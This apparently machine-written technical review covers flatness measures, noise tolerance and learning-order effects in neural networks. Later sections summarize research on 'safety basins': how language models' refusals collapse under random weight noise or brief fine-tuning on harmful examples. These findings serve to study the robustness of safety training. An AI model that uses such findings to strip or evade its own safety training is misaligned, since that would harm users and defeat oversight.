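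The local learning coefficient measures how quickly the flat region shrinks as one demands a lower loss. Lau and colleagues introduced it in 2023, building on a branch of statistics called singular learning theory. Let $V(c)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $c$ of the minimum. As $c$ approaches zero, the volume shrinks approximately as

$$V(c) \propto c^{\lambda}$$

and λ is the coefficient. When the loss is quadratic in $k$ directions and constant in the rest, the region's width in each curved direction is proportional to $\sqrt{c}$, so $V(c)$ is proportional to $c^{k/2}$ and λ is $k/2$. The coefficient thus counts curved directions, whatever their steepness. A direction in which the loss rises more slowly than a quadratic, such as with the fourth power of the distance, counts for less.

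These measures all summarize the same landscape, but they can rank behaviors differently. For a quadratic loss:

| Measure | What it takes from the curvatures | Billion-weight example |
|---|---|---|
| Average rise under equal noise | their sum | 100,000 |
| Worst-case rise | the largest one | 1,000 |
| Volume of the flat region | their product | infinite, unless something limits the flat directions |
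| Local learning coefficient | half the number that are not zero | 50 |

### Rescaling the weights

All but the last of these measures can change even when the network's outputs do not. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) studied networks of ReLU units in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. These units pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying the weights going into such a unit by 10 and dividing the weights coming out of it by 10 leaves the network's output the same for every input, but makes the loss landscape steeper in some directions and flatter in others.

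The smallest case has one incoming weight $a$ and one outgoing weight $b$, both positive. For an input of 1, the output is $ab$. If the correct output is 1, the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2$, and the trace of the Hessian at any minimum is $a^2+b^2$.

| Incoming weight $a$ | Outgoing weight $b$ | Output | Trace | Average rise at σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 100.01 | 0.50 |

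The same noise does fifty times as much damage to the second network, although both networks compute the same function. Dinh and colleagues proved that the largest curvature can be made arbitrarily high in this way. They also showed that the flat region around every minimum of these networks has infinite volume, because it extends along all the equivalent settings of the weights. All minima are therefore equally flat if flatness is defined by this volume. Scherlis and Belrose avoid the infinite volume by weighting it by the distribution of starting weights, so very distant settings contribute almost nothing.

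Rescaling can also reverse the order in which two behaviors fail, which matters more for a noise test. Suppose a network has two behaviors, each of which passes through its own hidden unit. Behavior A has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 3, and behavior B has the reverse. Both should produce an output of 3, and both have a trace of 10, so small amounts of noise damage them equally. Doubling the whole first layer and halving the second lowers A's trace to 6.25 and raises B's to 36.25, so B appears much more fragile. Halving the first layer and doubling the second would make A appear more fragile instead. Since the network's outputs are identical in all three cases, the ranking cannot reflect how well it learned either behavior.

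The usual solution is multiplicative noise, which is proportional to the weights. The average rise in the one-unit example is then $\sigma^2 + \sigma^4/2$ for any $a$ and $b$, so it is always the same for behaviors A and B. Adaptive sharpness measures the worst-case rise instead, with each weight's movement limited in proportion to its size. Noise scaled to each tensor removes the effect of rescaling whole layers, but not of rescaling single units.

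Proportional noise solves the problem of scale, but its effect depends on another arbitrary choice. Where a network multiplies by two matrices directly in a row, as in parts of an attention layer, one can rotate the first matrix and undo the rotation in the second without changing what the network computes. The rotation changes which individual weights are large, so it changes the average effect of proportional noise. The average effect of equal noise stays the same, because equal noise is equally strong in every direction.

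How much this matters in practice depends on whether training produces badly scaled networks. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) confirms that sharpness can be arbitrarily high when one of a network's matrices is small enough, but as its title indicates, training tends to avoid such solutions. The paper also includes an example in which sharpness grows without artificial rescaling. The product of $L$ numbers that all equal 1 is still 1, but its sharpness is $L-1$, so adding layers can increase sharpness without changing the output.

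### Whether flatness predicts generalization

The argument linking flatness to depth depends on networks at flat minima generalizing better, meaning they do better on data they haven't seen. If they don't, there is less reason to think that noise tolerance shows a network has learned a simple rule.

Foret and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison of 40 measures of network complexity, in which a measure based on sharpness had the highest correlation with generalization. But theorists had already found that flatness isn't enough by itself. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) gives a bound on a network's error with two parts, the rise in loss under noise and the size of the weights relative to the noise. A larger σ increases the first part and reduces the second. A network with huge weights could therefore look very tolerant of a fixed amount of noise even though the bound guarantees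 little about its performance on new data.

In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested adaptive sharpness, a scale-invariant measure, mostly in transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. Even this measure did not correlate well with generalization. It did correlate with training settings such as the learning rate, but those settings were sometimes associated with better generalization and sometimes with worse. In several cases, sharper networks did better on data that differed from the training data.

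Wen, Li and Ma (2023) analyzed small two-layer ReLU networks in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*. In one setting, they proved that flatness implies generalization. In another, some of the flattest networks generalized badly, and methods like sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) failed to find ones that generalized well. In a third, some of the flattest networks again generalized badly, but methods like SAM still found good ones. So even where SAM improves generalization, flatness may not be the reason.

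These results concern whole networks and their performance on new data, while a noise test compares behaviors within one network. This holds the learning rate and the rest of training constant, which removes one of the confounders that Andriushchenko and colleagues found, but not the dependence on the data and the task. A difference in noise tolerance between two behaviors is still a difference in curvature, but neither theory nor experiment justifies treating it as a general measure of how well the network learned them.

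### Typical and worst-case directions in language models

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) moved the weights of three chat models step by step in random and worst-case directions and scored the models' written answers. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter model from Mistral. The tests covered general knowledge (MMLU), mathematics (GSM8K), coding (HumanEval) and safety (AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse).

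In random directions, the scores formed what they call a basin. They hardly changed at first, then collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B kept its exact safety score up to σ = 0.001, and its exact scores on mathematics and general knowledge up to 0.0015. Its coding score fell more gradually:

| Noise scale σ | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding score | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0 |

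The width of the basin depended on both the model and the behavior. Safety was about as robust as general knowledge in Llama and Qwen, but much less robust in the Mistral model. Larger models had wider basins. Among six sizes of Qwen2.5, the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, barely had a basin, while the 32-billion model's was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion model's. Easier tasks also tended to have wider basins, so a wide basin may indicate an easy test as much as a deeply learned ability.

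Whether the basin has a flat floor depends on how answers are scored. Chen and colleagues found a flat floor when they scored each answer as right or wrong. When they scored the probabilities of answers, they found a smooth curve with no flat floor, in line with the trace formula, which predicts a rise in loss that starts at once and grows with σ². Chen and colleagues argue that the floor isn't only an effect of the right-or-wrong cutoff, because inside the basin the model often reworded its answers and still got them right. The rewording shows that the model's output was changing, but a grader that ignores wording would hide such changes. The flat floor therefore doesn't show that noise leaves the underlying mechanism intact.

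To test the worst case, Chen and colleagues used gradient-based optimization to search for the most damaging step of the same total length as the random noise. Every score in every model had already collapsed completely at the smallest distance they plotted, so the plots don't show how short a step would have been enough.

For Qwen2.5-7B, they put the edge of the basin at σ = 0.003, where the safety score still averaged at least 0.9. (The paper also reports much larger scales for the same basin, but only 0.003 matches the radius it gives.) Noise of this scale moves the weights a distance of about 251, while they measured a distance of only 26 between the chat model and the base model it was trained from. Random noise can therefore move the weights almost ten times as far as instruction training did and leave most refusals in place. A step of length 26 directly back to the base model would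 undo all of that training.

Fine-tuning on AdvBench, this time to make the model comply with its harmful requests, moved the weights even less, with a change of length 0.071 at a low learning rate. When Chen and colleagues moved the weights farther in the direction of such an update, safety collapsed quickly while mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up. This result is more informative about removing safety than the worst-case search, which ruined everything at once. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, gave a narrower basin than random noise. The direction toward an official long-context version of Qwen gave a basin similar to the one from random noise.

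Chen and colleagues also prove a link between random and worst-case tolerance. Let $S_\sigma(w)$ be the model's average score, between 0 and 1, under noise of scale σ. After any change of length $\Delta$, this average is at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\big(S_\sigma(w)\big) - \frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The reason is that noise already moves the weights by about σ in every direction, including the worst one. If the model does well on average under the noise, then a deliberate step much shorter than σ cannot do much harm. The guarantee applies to the noisy model, though, and not to the original.

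The guarantee is also very weak. With σ = 0.003 and an average score of 0.9, the guaranteed score falls to 0.5 after a step of length 0.004 and to about 0.02 after a step of length 0.01. Even the short AdvBench update is seven times longer than the 0.01 step. The random noise, at length 251, is more than 60,000 times longer than the step that lowers the guarantee to 0.5. A noise test therefore sets a lower limit on directed tolerance, but the limit is too low to show that a behavior would survive realistic fine-tuning.

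Chen and colleagues nevertheless expect noise tolerance to predict how well a model withstands ordinary fine-tuning. Since fine-tuning is meant to improve a model, they reason, it should do less harm than random noise. To test this, they pretrained small language models of 127 million parameters in several ways. One method, which they call GO, adds fresh Gaussian noise to the weights before computing each training step, so it minimizes the average loss under noise. By the trace formula, this is close to minimizing the loss plus $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\mathrm{tr}(H)$. They compared it with ordinary training, with SAM, and with continuous dropout, which multiplies the activity of units by random factors. They then either added noise or fine-tuned on new data, and measured the loss on the original kind of text:

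| Pretraining method | Unchanged | Noise, σ = 0.035 | Tuned on web text | Tuned on mathematics | Tuned on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (AdamW) | 3.05 | 7.41 | 8.53 | 7.64 | 8.07 |
| SAM (ρ = 1.0) | 3.08 | 5.01 | 8.26 | 5.88 | 5.55 |
| Continuous dropout (0.1) | 3.06 | 4.97 | 10.42 | 11.79 | 11.72 |
| GO | 3.11 | 3.52 | 6.69 | 4.57 | 5.18 |

GO gave the best results in every column except the first, which supports the paper's view that noise training helps against forgetting. The paper also describes a strict correspondence between noise tolerance and resistance to fine-tuning, but the dropout model contradicts this. It tolerated noise as well as the SAM model and much better than the ordinary one, but lost more than either on all three kinds of fine-tuning.

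Fine-tuning did more damage than noise in every row of this table, even though it moved the weights only about one hundredth as far (about 4, compared with about 390).

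## Does longer or earlier training make a behavior more tolerant of noise?

The longer small language models train, the more a given amount of weight noise hurts them, at least as measured by overall training loss. One might have expected whatever a network has practiced longest to survive the most damage.

### Progressive sensitivity

Springer and colleagues trained language models with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters on between 4 billion and 128 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text. They then added noise of a fixed size, scaled to the spread of the starting weights, to the trained weights and measured perplexity on text from the same source. Without noise, perplexity fell as training got longer. But noise raised perplexity by steadily larger amounts as training got longer, a pattern they call progressive sensitivity.

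Together, these two trends give the noisy models a U-shaped curve. At first, extra training improves the model faster than it adds sensitivity, so the noisy model improves too. Eventually, the added sensitivity outweighs the improvement, and more training makes the noisy model worse. This turning point comes earlier with larger noise, and with small noise it may come only after a great deal of training.

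Whether longer training reduces noise tolerance therefore depends on whether we measure tolerance by how much performance a model loses to noise or by how well it performs with the noise added. Before the turning point, the model with more training loses more performance but still has the lower perplexity under noise.

### Why learning more can add fragility

Springer and colleagues explain progressive sensitivity with a much simpler network, which multiplies its input by two $d \times d$ matrices in a row. It has to learn a fixed matrix $A$, and its loss is

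$$L = \|W_1W_2 - A\|^2$$

The singular values of $A$, which they call features, measure how strongly $A$ acts in each of its main directions. Earlier theoretical work had shown that such a network, starting from small weights, learns the features one after another, beginning with the strongest. Call their strengths $s_1 > s_2 > \dots > s_d$. If the network has learned the first $n$ features and both layers carry them equally, noise of scale $\gamma$ on every weight gives an average loss of

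$$\sum_{i>n} s_i^2 \;+\; 2d\gamma^2\sum_{i\le n} s_i \;+\; d^3\gamma^4$$

The first sum is the loss from features the network hasn't learned yet. The second is the damage that noise does through the features it has learned, and the last term stays the same throughout training. Learning feature $n$ removes $s_n^2$ from the first sum and adds $2d\gamma^2 s_n$ to the second, so the loss under noise changes by

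$$s_n\,(2d\gamma^2 - s_n)$$

Learning a feature lowers the noisy network's loss only if the feature is stronger than $2d\gamma^2$. With $d = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, this threshold is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 1 then lowers the loss by 0.5, but learning one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. The network learns the strong features first, so its loss under noise falls and then rises, which gives the U shape.

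The extra damage occurs because each layer's weights multiply the noise in the other layer. Before the network learns a feature, the weights for it are close to zero in both layers, so noise in either layer has little effect on the output. Learning the feature makes these weights larger, which increases the effect of the noise.

Real language models are nonlinear, and their sensitivity grows for other reasons too. When Springer and colleagues added small noise to three of their 30-million-parameter models, the loss rose about as much as expected from its curvature, but larger noise raised it well above that prediction.

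### Fine-tuning after long pretraining

Springer and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned their small models on mathematics, code and other tasks. At a fixed learning rate, fine-tuning raised perplexity on the original web text more in models with longer pretraining. The distance the weights moved depended mainly on the learning rate and hardly at all on the length of pretraining, so a change of about the same size raised perplexity more in the models pretrained for longer.

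Springer and colleagues also tested OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in its pretraining to follow instructions, using the best learning rate for each. The checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse than the one trained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% worse on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did about as well as one trained on 1.5 trillion. They call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

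The effect did not appear in OLMo-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. One possible reason is that the larger model had been trained on only about a seventh as much text per parameter. If so, the effect might appear with more training, but the experiment can't show whether it would.

The OLMo-1B checkpoints come from a single training run in which the learning rate fell over time, so the later checkpoints had both more training and a lower learning rate. The small-model experiments were designed to avoid this complication.

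### Training length or learning-rate decay

Developers usually lower the learning rate as pretraining goes on. This decay can reduce noise tolerance by letting training settle in minima where the loss curves more sharply. In a direction with curvature $h$, a step of ordinary gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1 - \eta h$. If $h$ is greater than $2/\eta$, each step overshoots and lands farther from the minimum, so training cannot settle there. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth raises this limit tenfold. Developers train language models with more complicated update rules, so the limit is only a rough guide for them.

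*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) studies quantization, a disturbance similar to noise. Quantization stores weights at lower precision, which shifts most of them slightly. In SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, the damage from quantization rose early in training, stayed roughly level for about 10 trillion tokens while the learning rate was constant, and rose sharply when the learning rate began to decay.

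They then trained their own model with 160 million parameters on up to 100 billion tokens, and started the decay at several different points. The damage after decay was about the same however many tokens the model had seen. When they used a cosine schedule, in which the rate falls gradually throughout training, the damage did grow with the number of tokens. They concluded that earlier studies had blamed the amount of data for what was mostly an effect of the learning rate. (In a smaller model, with 70 million parameters, the damage still grew somewhat with more data even without the cosine schedule.)

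In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) found a similar pattern with Gaussian noise. They added noise with σ = 0.00001 to checkpoints of five language models and measured how much the next-word probabilities changed. In SmolLM3 and in Apertus, an 8-billion-parameter model, the change stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose sharply when the learning rate decayed. At that point, fine-tuning also began to do more damage to SmolLM3's other abilities.

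Rofin and colleagues tested the cause directly by training a SmolLM3 checkpoint for 2,000 more steps, once at a constant learning rate and once with the rate falling to zero over the second half. Contrary to their expectation, sensitivity was about the same in both runs and, if anything, fell slightly. They suspect that the run was too short or that using different training data affected the result. They acknowledge that the rest of their evidence is correlational.

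Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained whole models with and without learning rate decay. In their 1-billion-parameter models, decay made the trace of the Hessian two to three times as large. By the trace formula, a model with decay would tolerate about 30% to 40% less noise for the same small rise in loss. The models without decay had a higher loss after pretraining, but after fine-tuning they beat the best model with decay by 0.3 points at 1 billion parameters and 1.1 points at 8 billion. When pretraining lasted 2 trillion tokens, the advantage at 1 billion parameters was 0.7 points.

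Learning-rate decay may be only part of the explanation. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained models with 20 to 150 million parameters on up to 192 billion tokens. A higher peak learning rate, a shorter decay and SAM each reduced the damage from Gaussian noise. But with the standard optimizer, models became more sensitive with longer training. Damage from quantization was greatest after the longest training, even when the learning rate stayed constant until the last 10% of the run.

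The effects of training length and learning-rate decay are hard to separate because a longer run usually has a longer decay. Springer and colleagues' small models all ended at a learning rate of zero, so a difference in final rates cannot explain their result. But their cosine schedule keeps the rate below a tenth of its peak for roughly the last 18% of training, which is about 0.7 billion tokens in the shortest run and 24 billion in the longest. Their models could have become more sensitive to noise because of the total amount of training or the amount at low rates.

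It is also unclear how much of the damage from fine-tuning comes from curvature. Springer and colleagues found that fine-tuning one of their models far enough raised the loss well above what curvature predicted. Watts and colleagues fine-tuned on code and usually found a loss below the prediction. Curvature at the starting point therefore does not reliably predict the loss when the weights move far.

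Models with the same amount of training can differ greatly in how much noise they tolerate. A difference in noise tolerance between two models is therefore weak evidence of which one trained longer, unless their learning rates followed the same schedule.

### Noise followed by more training

All of these experiments disturb a model and then test it or fine-tune it on something else. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, instead made a tiny disturbance in the middle of pretraining and then continued training as before. They trained a model with 77 million parameters for 5,000 steps. At various checkpoints, they made two copies of the model, disturbed the weights of one by a nominal 0.00001, and trained both on the same examples.

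The effect depended strongly on the checkpoint. After a disturbance at step 2,000 and 200 more steps of training, the two copies disagreed on the most likely next token 35.7% of the time. They gave different answers to 16.2% of benchmark questions, and only 0.8% of the texts they wrote were identical. Yet their losses were nearly the same. On 200 questions about everyday physics, the disturbance changed 28 answers but left accuracy at 56%, because as many answers became correct as became incorrect.

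The same disturbance had far less effect at step 4,000 than at step 2,000. After 1,000 more steps, copies from step 4,000 disagreed on 1% to 1.5% of next tokens, compared with about 27% for copies from step 2,000. Two more training runs also had sensitive and stable periods, though at different steps. In a version of OLMo with about 1.5 billion parameters, disagreement after 200 steps averaged 2.3%.

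Liu and colleagues measured this sensitivity by how much further training magnifies a small difference, whereas a noise test measures how well the finished network works with altered weights. They got similar results when they left the weights alone and disturbed only the training program's running averages of past slopes. A noise test could not detect that disturbance, because the two copies have identical weights at first and so give identical answers.

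The two kinds of sensitivity can move in opposite directions. Across ten checkpoints, the copies' later updates diverged less when the learning rate was lower (the correlation between rate and divergence was 0.984). The decay studies, however, found that lowering the rate makes a model more sensitive to noise. Gradient descent may explain both results. One training step multiplies a small difference between two copies by $1 - \eta h$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $h$ is the curvature, whereas the damage from noise depends only on $h$. If decay cuts the rate to a tenth and the curvature triples, noise does three times as much damage, but $\eta h$ falls by 70%.

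Many of the changed predictions were probably near-ties between two answers. Liu and colleagues point out that near-ties can reverse with little effect on the loss. A changed answer after such a disturbance is therefore weak evidence that the model had learned the answer superficially. Training the two copies on the same examples in different orders made their updates diverge more than the disturbance did.

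### From the whole loss to a single behavior

Progressive sensitivity concerns the average loss over all the training text. It doesn't reveal how sensitive one behavior is, even if one knows when the model learned it. If behavior $b$ accounts for a fraction $p_b$ of the text and has its own loss $L_b$, then

$$L = \sum_b p_b L_b, \qquad \mathrm{tr}(H) = \sum_b p_b\,\mathrm{tr}(H_b)$$

Suppose a behavior accounts for one token in 10,000 and starts with average curvature. If its curvature increased tenfold, the total curvature would rise by less than 0.1%. The total could also double while that behavior became less sensitive to noise. A refusal learned in fine-tuning may not appear in the pretraining loss at all.

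The two-matrix network gives a clear example of this gap. When noise disturbs the weights, the strength with which the network expresses a learned feature $i$ varies around $s_i$ with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{2\gamma^2 s_i + d\gamma^4}$$

The number of features the network has learned does not appear in this formula. As training continues, the whole loss becomes more sensitive to noise, but the strength of each feature the network already knows remains exactly as stable as before. (The noise does add more unwanted output in other directions, which is where the extra loss comes from.)

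The features do differ in how well they withstand noise. With $d = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.05$ as before, the noise changes a feature of strength 1 by about 7.5% of its value, and a feature of strength 0.2 by about 20%. In this network, the weaker feature's low strength causes both its fragility and its late learning, so the comparison doesn't show that late learning causes fragility.

### Early and late learning

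People recognize and name words faster if they learned them early in life, which psychologists call an age-of-acquisition effect. Neural networks trained on words can show a similar advantage. *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, a 2013 article, places this effect at one end of a range and catastrophic forgetting at the other, where learning something new wipes out what the network learned before.

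Which of the two happens depends largely on whether the early material keeps appearing in training, as it did in Ellis and Lambon Ralph's experiment. *Age of Acquisition Effect* (2019) explains that learning a new word can destroy an older one if the older word never comes up again.

Part of the explanation is that these older networks use units whose activity $a$ ranges from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights leading into such a unit in proportion to $a(1-a)$. This factor is 0.25 when the activity is 0.5, as it tends to be at the start, but only about 0.05 once training has pushed the activity to 0.95. Words learned early therefore shape the weights while the weights are still easy to change. Modern language models mostly use other kinds of units, so this explanation may not apply to them.

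*Two words as one* (2019) reports that the advantage of early learning is larger when the link between input and output is arbitrary, as between a picture and its name, than when it is regular, as between spelling and sound. A network can probably learn a regular word late by reusing what it learned from earlier words. If language models work the same way, the time of learning should matter more for an arbitrary rule, such as a backdoor trigger, than for a behavior that builds on patterns the model already knows.

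*Age-of-acquisition affects object recognition and compound word identification* (2026) describes another theory, that concepts learned in childhood gain more links to other concepts, which makes them harder to forget and protects them from cognitive decline. On this view, early learning helps only because it leaves more time to form links, so a concept learned late should be just as durable if it has as many links.

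Some evidence suggests that language models also lose late-learned material first. *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024) fine-tuned models on a set of tasks, then trained them further to forget those tasks. It counted an example as learned once the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 0.6, and as forgotten once that probability fell to 0.6 or below. The first examples a model learned were typically the last it forgot, though the correlation was modest.

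This may have little to do with when the model learned each example. The researchers note that fine-tuning adapted the models to the tasks without teaching them new abilities, so the order of learning may reflect what the models already knew. An example whose probability starts close to 0.6 will cross that threshold early in fine-tuning. If its probability also ends up higher than that of the other examples, it will take longer to fall back below 0.6.

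*Forgetting Order of Continual Learning* (Hacohen and Tuytelaars, 2024) found a strong correlation between when an image classifier learned an image and whether it forgot that image when it later learned new tasks. The classifiers rarely forgot images they had learned early and more often forgot those they had learned late. But the images a classifier learns first may also be the easiest, and they could survive for that reason alone.

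When a network learns whole tasks one after another, the order of loss reverses. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) trained networks on two tasks in both orders and compared their performance on the same task when it came first and when it came last. A network does better on the task it learned last because its weights end up near the best values for that task, while learning the second task damages the first. The paper describes this result as close to true by construction.

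Language models go through both kinds of training. Pretraining keeps most of its material mixed together throughout, which favors whatever the model learned early. Later fine-tuning often leaves out the pretraining text, which favors the newest behavior. So the research on learning order gives no general reason to expect behaviors learned in fine-tuning to be more fragile than those learned in pretraining.

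These studies also measure forgetting caused by further training, which can remove behaviors in a different order than random noise does. Munro and Cottrell damaged finished networks directly, but could not separate the effect of early learning from that of extra practice.

A cleaner experiment would teach a language model the same invented facts at different points in otherwise identical training runs, with each fact appearing equally often. The researchers would then add noise to the finished models and measure the loss only on facts that the models had given the same probability before the noise. Without this matching, a fact learned early might be closer to failing before any noise was added, because the model may have partly forgotten it.

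## Which behaviors fail first under the same noise

Comparing two behaviors of one model avoids a problem with comparing different models, because both behaviors depend on the same weights and receive the same noise. Badkur and Dak did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At σ = 0.2, with noise scaled to each tensor, the model kept 82.2% of its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but only 45.1% of its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They report a p-value of 0.033, which is moderate evidence that abilities degrade at different rates.

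Instruction following didn't fail first, even though language models learn it mostly in fine-tuning and are trained on arithmetic throughout pretraining. This isn't strong evidence against the idea that recently learned behaviors are the most fragile, because the two tests also differ in ways unrelated to when the model learned each skill.

### Chained steps

To solve a GSM8K problem, a model usually writes out several steps of working, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the answer. If each step is right with probability $r$ and mistakes are independent, an answer with $n$ steps is right with probability $r^n$. At 98% reliability per step, a 20-step answer succeeds about 67% of the time:

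$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

| Reliability of each step | 1 step | 5 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 98% | 98% | 90% | 67% |
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 36% |

If noise lowers the reliability of each step from 99% to 95%, the success rate falls by 4 percentage points on a one-step task and by 46 points on a 20-step task.

A modest difference in length would be enough to explain Badkur and Dak's ranking. Suppose that noise makes each step equally likely to fail in both tests. The number of steps in a mathematics answer, divided by the number in an instruction-following answer, would then have to be

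$$\frac{\ln 0.451}{\ln 0.822} \approx 4.1$$

A ratio of about four is plausible. IFEval uses a program to check whether a response obeyed instructions such as a word limit, so a factual mistake doesn't lower the score.

Chained steps also lower the noise scale at which a task loses half its score. A one-step task reaches that point when the step fails 50% of the time, but a 20-step task reaches it when each step fails only 3.4% of the time. If the failure rate grows with $\sigma^2$, the 20-step task loses half its score at about a quarter of the noise scale, even though the network performs each step equally well in both tasks.

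Assuming that mistakes are independent probably exaggerates the effect of answer length. The noise stays the same throughout an answer, so one draw may disrupt every multiplication while another doesn't affect multiplication at all. If half the draws leave each step 100% reliable and the other half make it 96% reliable, the average is still 98%, but 20-step answers succeed 72% of the time instead of the 67% expected with independent mistakes. Some models can also correct their own mistakes. A researcher could remove most of the effect of length by giving the damaged model a correct partial solution and scoring only the next step.

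### Likelihoods and written answers

Badkur and Dak also added noise to one component of the network at a time. At first, different abilities seemed to depend on different components. They then scored one test, MMLU, in two ways with the same noise. Likelihood scoring compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options, while the other method scores the choice the model writes.

With noise of σ = 2.0 on the attention weights of layer 29, the model kept 47.4% of its score when scored by likelihood but only 4.4% when it had to write its answers. The scoring program could not find an answer in 93.1% of the written responses. Badkur and Dak concluded that the results differed more between scoring methods than between abilities, and that likelihood scores cannot establish that a model still generates usable answers after a change to its weights.

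The two scores may be more consistent as measures of the model's knowledge than they appear. If the undamaged model scored 65% by both methods, its likelihood score fell to about 31%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Its written score fell to about 3% of all questions, but the program could read only 6.9% of its responses, and about 41% of those were right. On these assumptions, both methods suggest that some knowledge survived, and most of the gap comes from responses the program could not read.

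A ranking of behaviors can depend on which ones the researcher scores by likelihood. If a knowledge test uses likelihoods and a mathematics test uses written answers, mathematics will look more fragile even if noise harms both abilities equally.

### How refusals fail

Refusals were the exception in Badkur and Dak's results because the refusal score varied widely between noise draws, with a standard deviation of 68% of the mean.

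An earlier study of the shape of the degradation curve, *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), suggests a reason. The researchers tested four open chat models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-instruct, Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5. They moved each model's weights forwards and backwards along a random direction, scaled so that a distance of α = 0.25 changes each layer's weights by a quarter of their norm. At each point, they gave the model 80 harmful requests from AdvBench and counted the responses that contained no refusal phrase.

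Near the original weights, the models kept refusing harmful requests. Farther away, refusals collapsed over a short distance. Peng and colleagues called the region where the models kept refusing a safety basin. The basin had a similar shape when they used a safety classifier to judge the responses and when they tested another set of harmful requests. Llama-2's 13-billion-parameter model had a wider basin than its 7-billion-parameter model.

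A step like this can make scores vary greatly between draws. Near the edge of the basin, a small difference in how harmful a draw is determines whether the model loses most of its refusals or keeps them. For scores to vary this much, the requests must fail together. If a model refused half of 100 requests on average and noise affected each request independently, the refusal rate would vary by only 5 points between draws, or 10% of its mean. Independent failures could produce a spread of 68% only if the model refused about 2% of the requests. So unless the noise had removed almost all refusals, some draws probably affected many requests in the same way.

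Llama-2-7B-chat could stop refusing harmful requests while still writing fluently. Its perplexity on ordinary conversation stayed low until α passed about 0.4 in either direction. At α = −0.25, it correctly solved a word problem about a company's spending but no longer refused a harmful request. At α = +0.25, along the same line, it still refused the request but replied that the word problem was unclear.

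A noise draw $\varepsilon$ is as likely as its opposite $-\varepsilon$, so chance decided which behavior failed first in this example. The curvature term at the original weights, $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^{\top}H\varepsilon$, is the same for both draws, so the difference in outcome must come from the slope of the loss on each behavior or from terms that matter only in larger steps. The example covers only one prompt of each kind, but it shows why a ranking from a single draw is unreliable.

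Peng and colleagues also tested Llama-2-7B-chat on three MMLU subjects: abstract algebra, US history and US foreign policy. These scores changed gradually, and two were highest slightly away from the original weights, at α = 0.2 for algebra and 0.15 for foreign policy. They concluded that the basin shape is unique to safety. But they scored refusals from written responses and knowledge from likelihoods. Later experiments that scored written answers found a flat floor and a sudden collapse for mathematics and general knowledge too. So a sudden collapse is not a sign that safety training in particular is shallow.

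### What the width of a safety basin depends on

How well refusals withstand noise depends on the prompt as well as the weights. Peng and colleagues summarized each basin with a score called VISAGE, the average percentage of harmful requests that failed at random points up to α = 0.5, excluding points where every request succeeded. They also varied the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 scored 20.8 with no system prompt, 74.1 with its own default prompt, and 85.7 with Llama 2's safety-focused prompt.

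The weights were identical in all three cases, so these differences cannot reflect how deeply training had changed them. Part of the gap may have existed before any noise was added, because VISAGE also falls when the undamaged model refuses less often. The score also leaves out points where refusals have failed completely, so a narrow basin can score as high as a wide one. Peng and colleagues describe the score as an average depth and leave a separate measure of width to future work.

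Peng and colleagues proposed that VISAGE predicts how well refusals survive fine-tuning. Their main evidence is a comparison of two models:

| | Llama-2-7B-chat | Vicuna-7B-v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| VISAGE score | 85.3 | 73.3 |
| Harmful requests that succeeded, original model | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| After fine-tuning on 10 harmful examples | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | 95.4% | 96.7% |

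The model with the higher score did slightly better, but two models are too few to establish a relationship. Both lost most of their refusals after training on ten examples, but kept nearly all of them when the researchers mixed 100 safe examples with the 100 harmful ones.

Random directions reveal little about fine-tuning because fine-tuning does not move the weights at random. *AsFT* (2025), which uses the basin to keep fine-tuned models safe, defines it formally. For two random directions $\hat d_1$ and $\hat d_2$, the basin is the set of distances $\alpha$ and $\beta$, within chosen limits, for which

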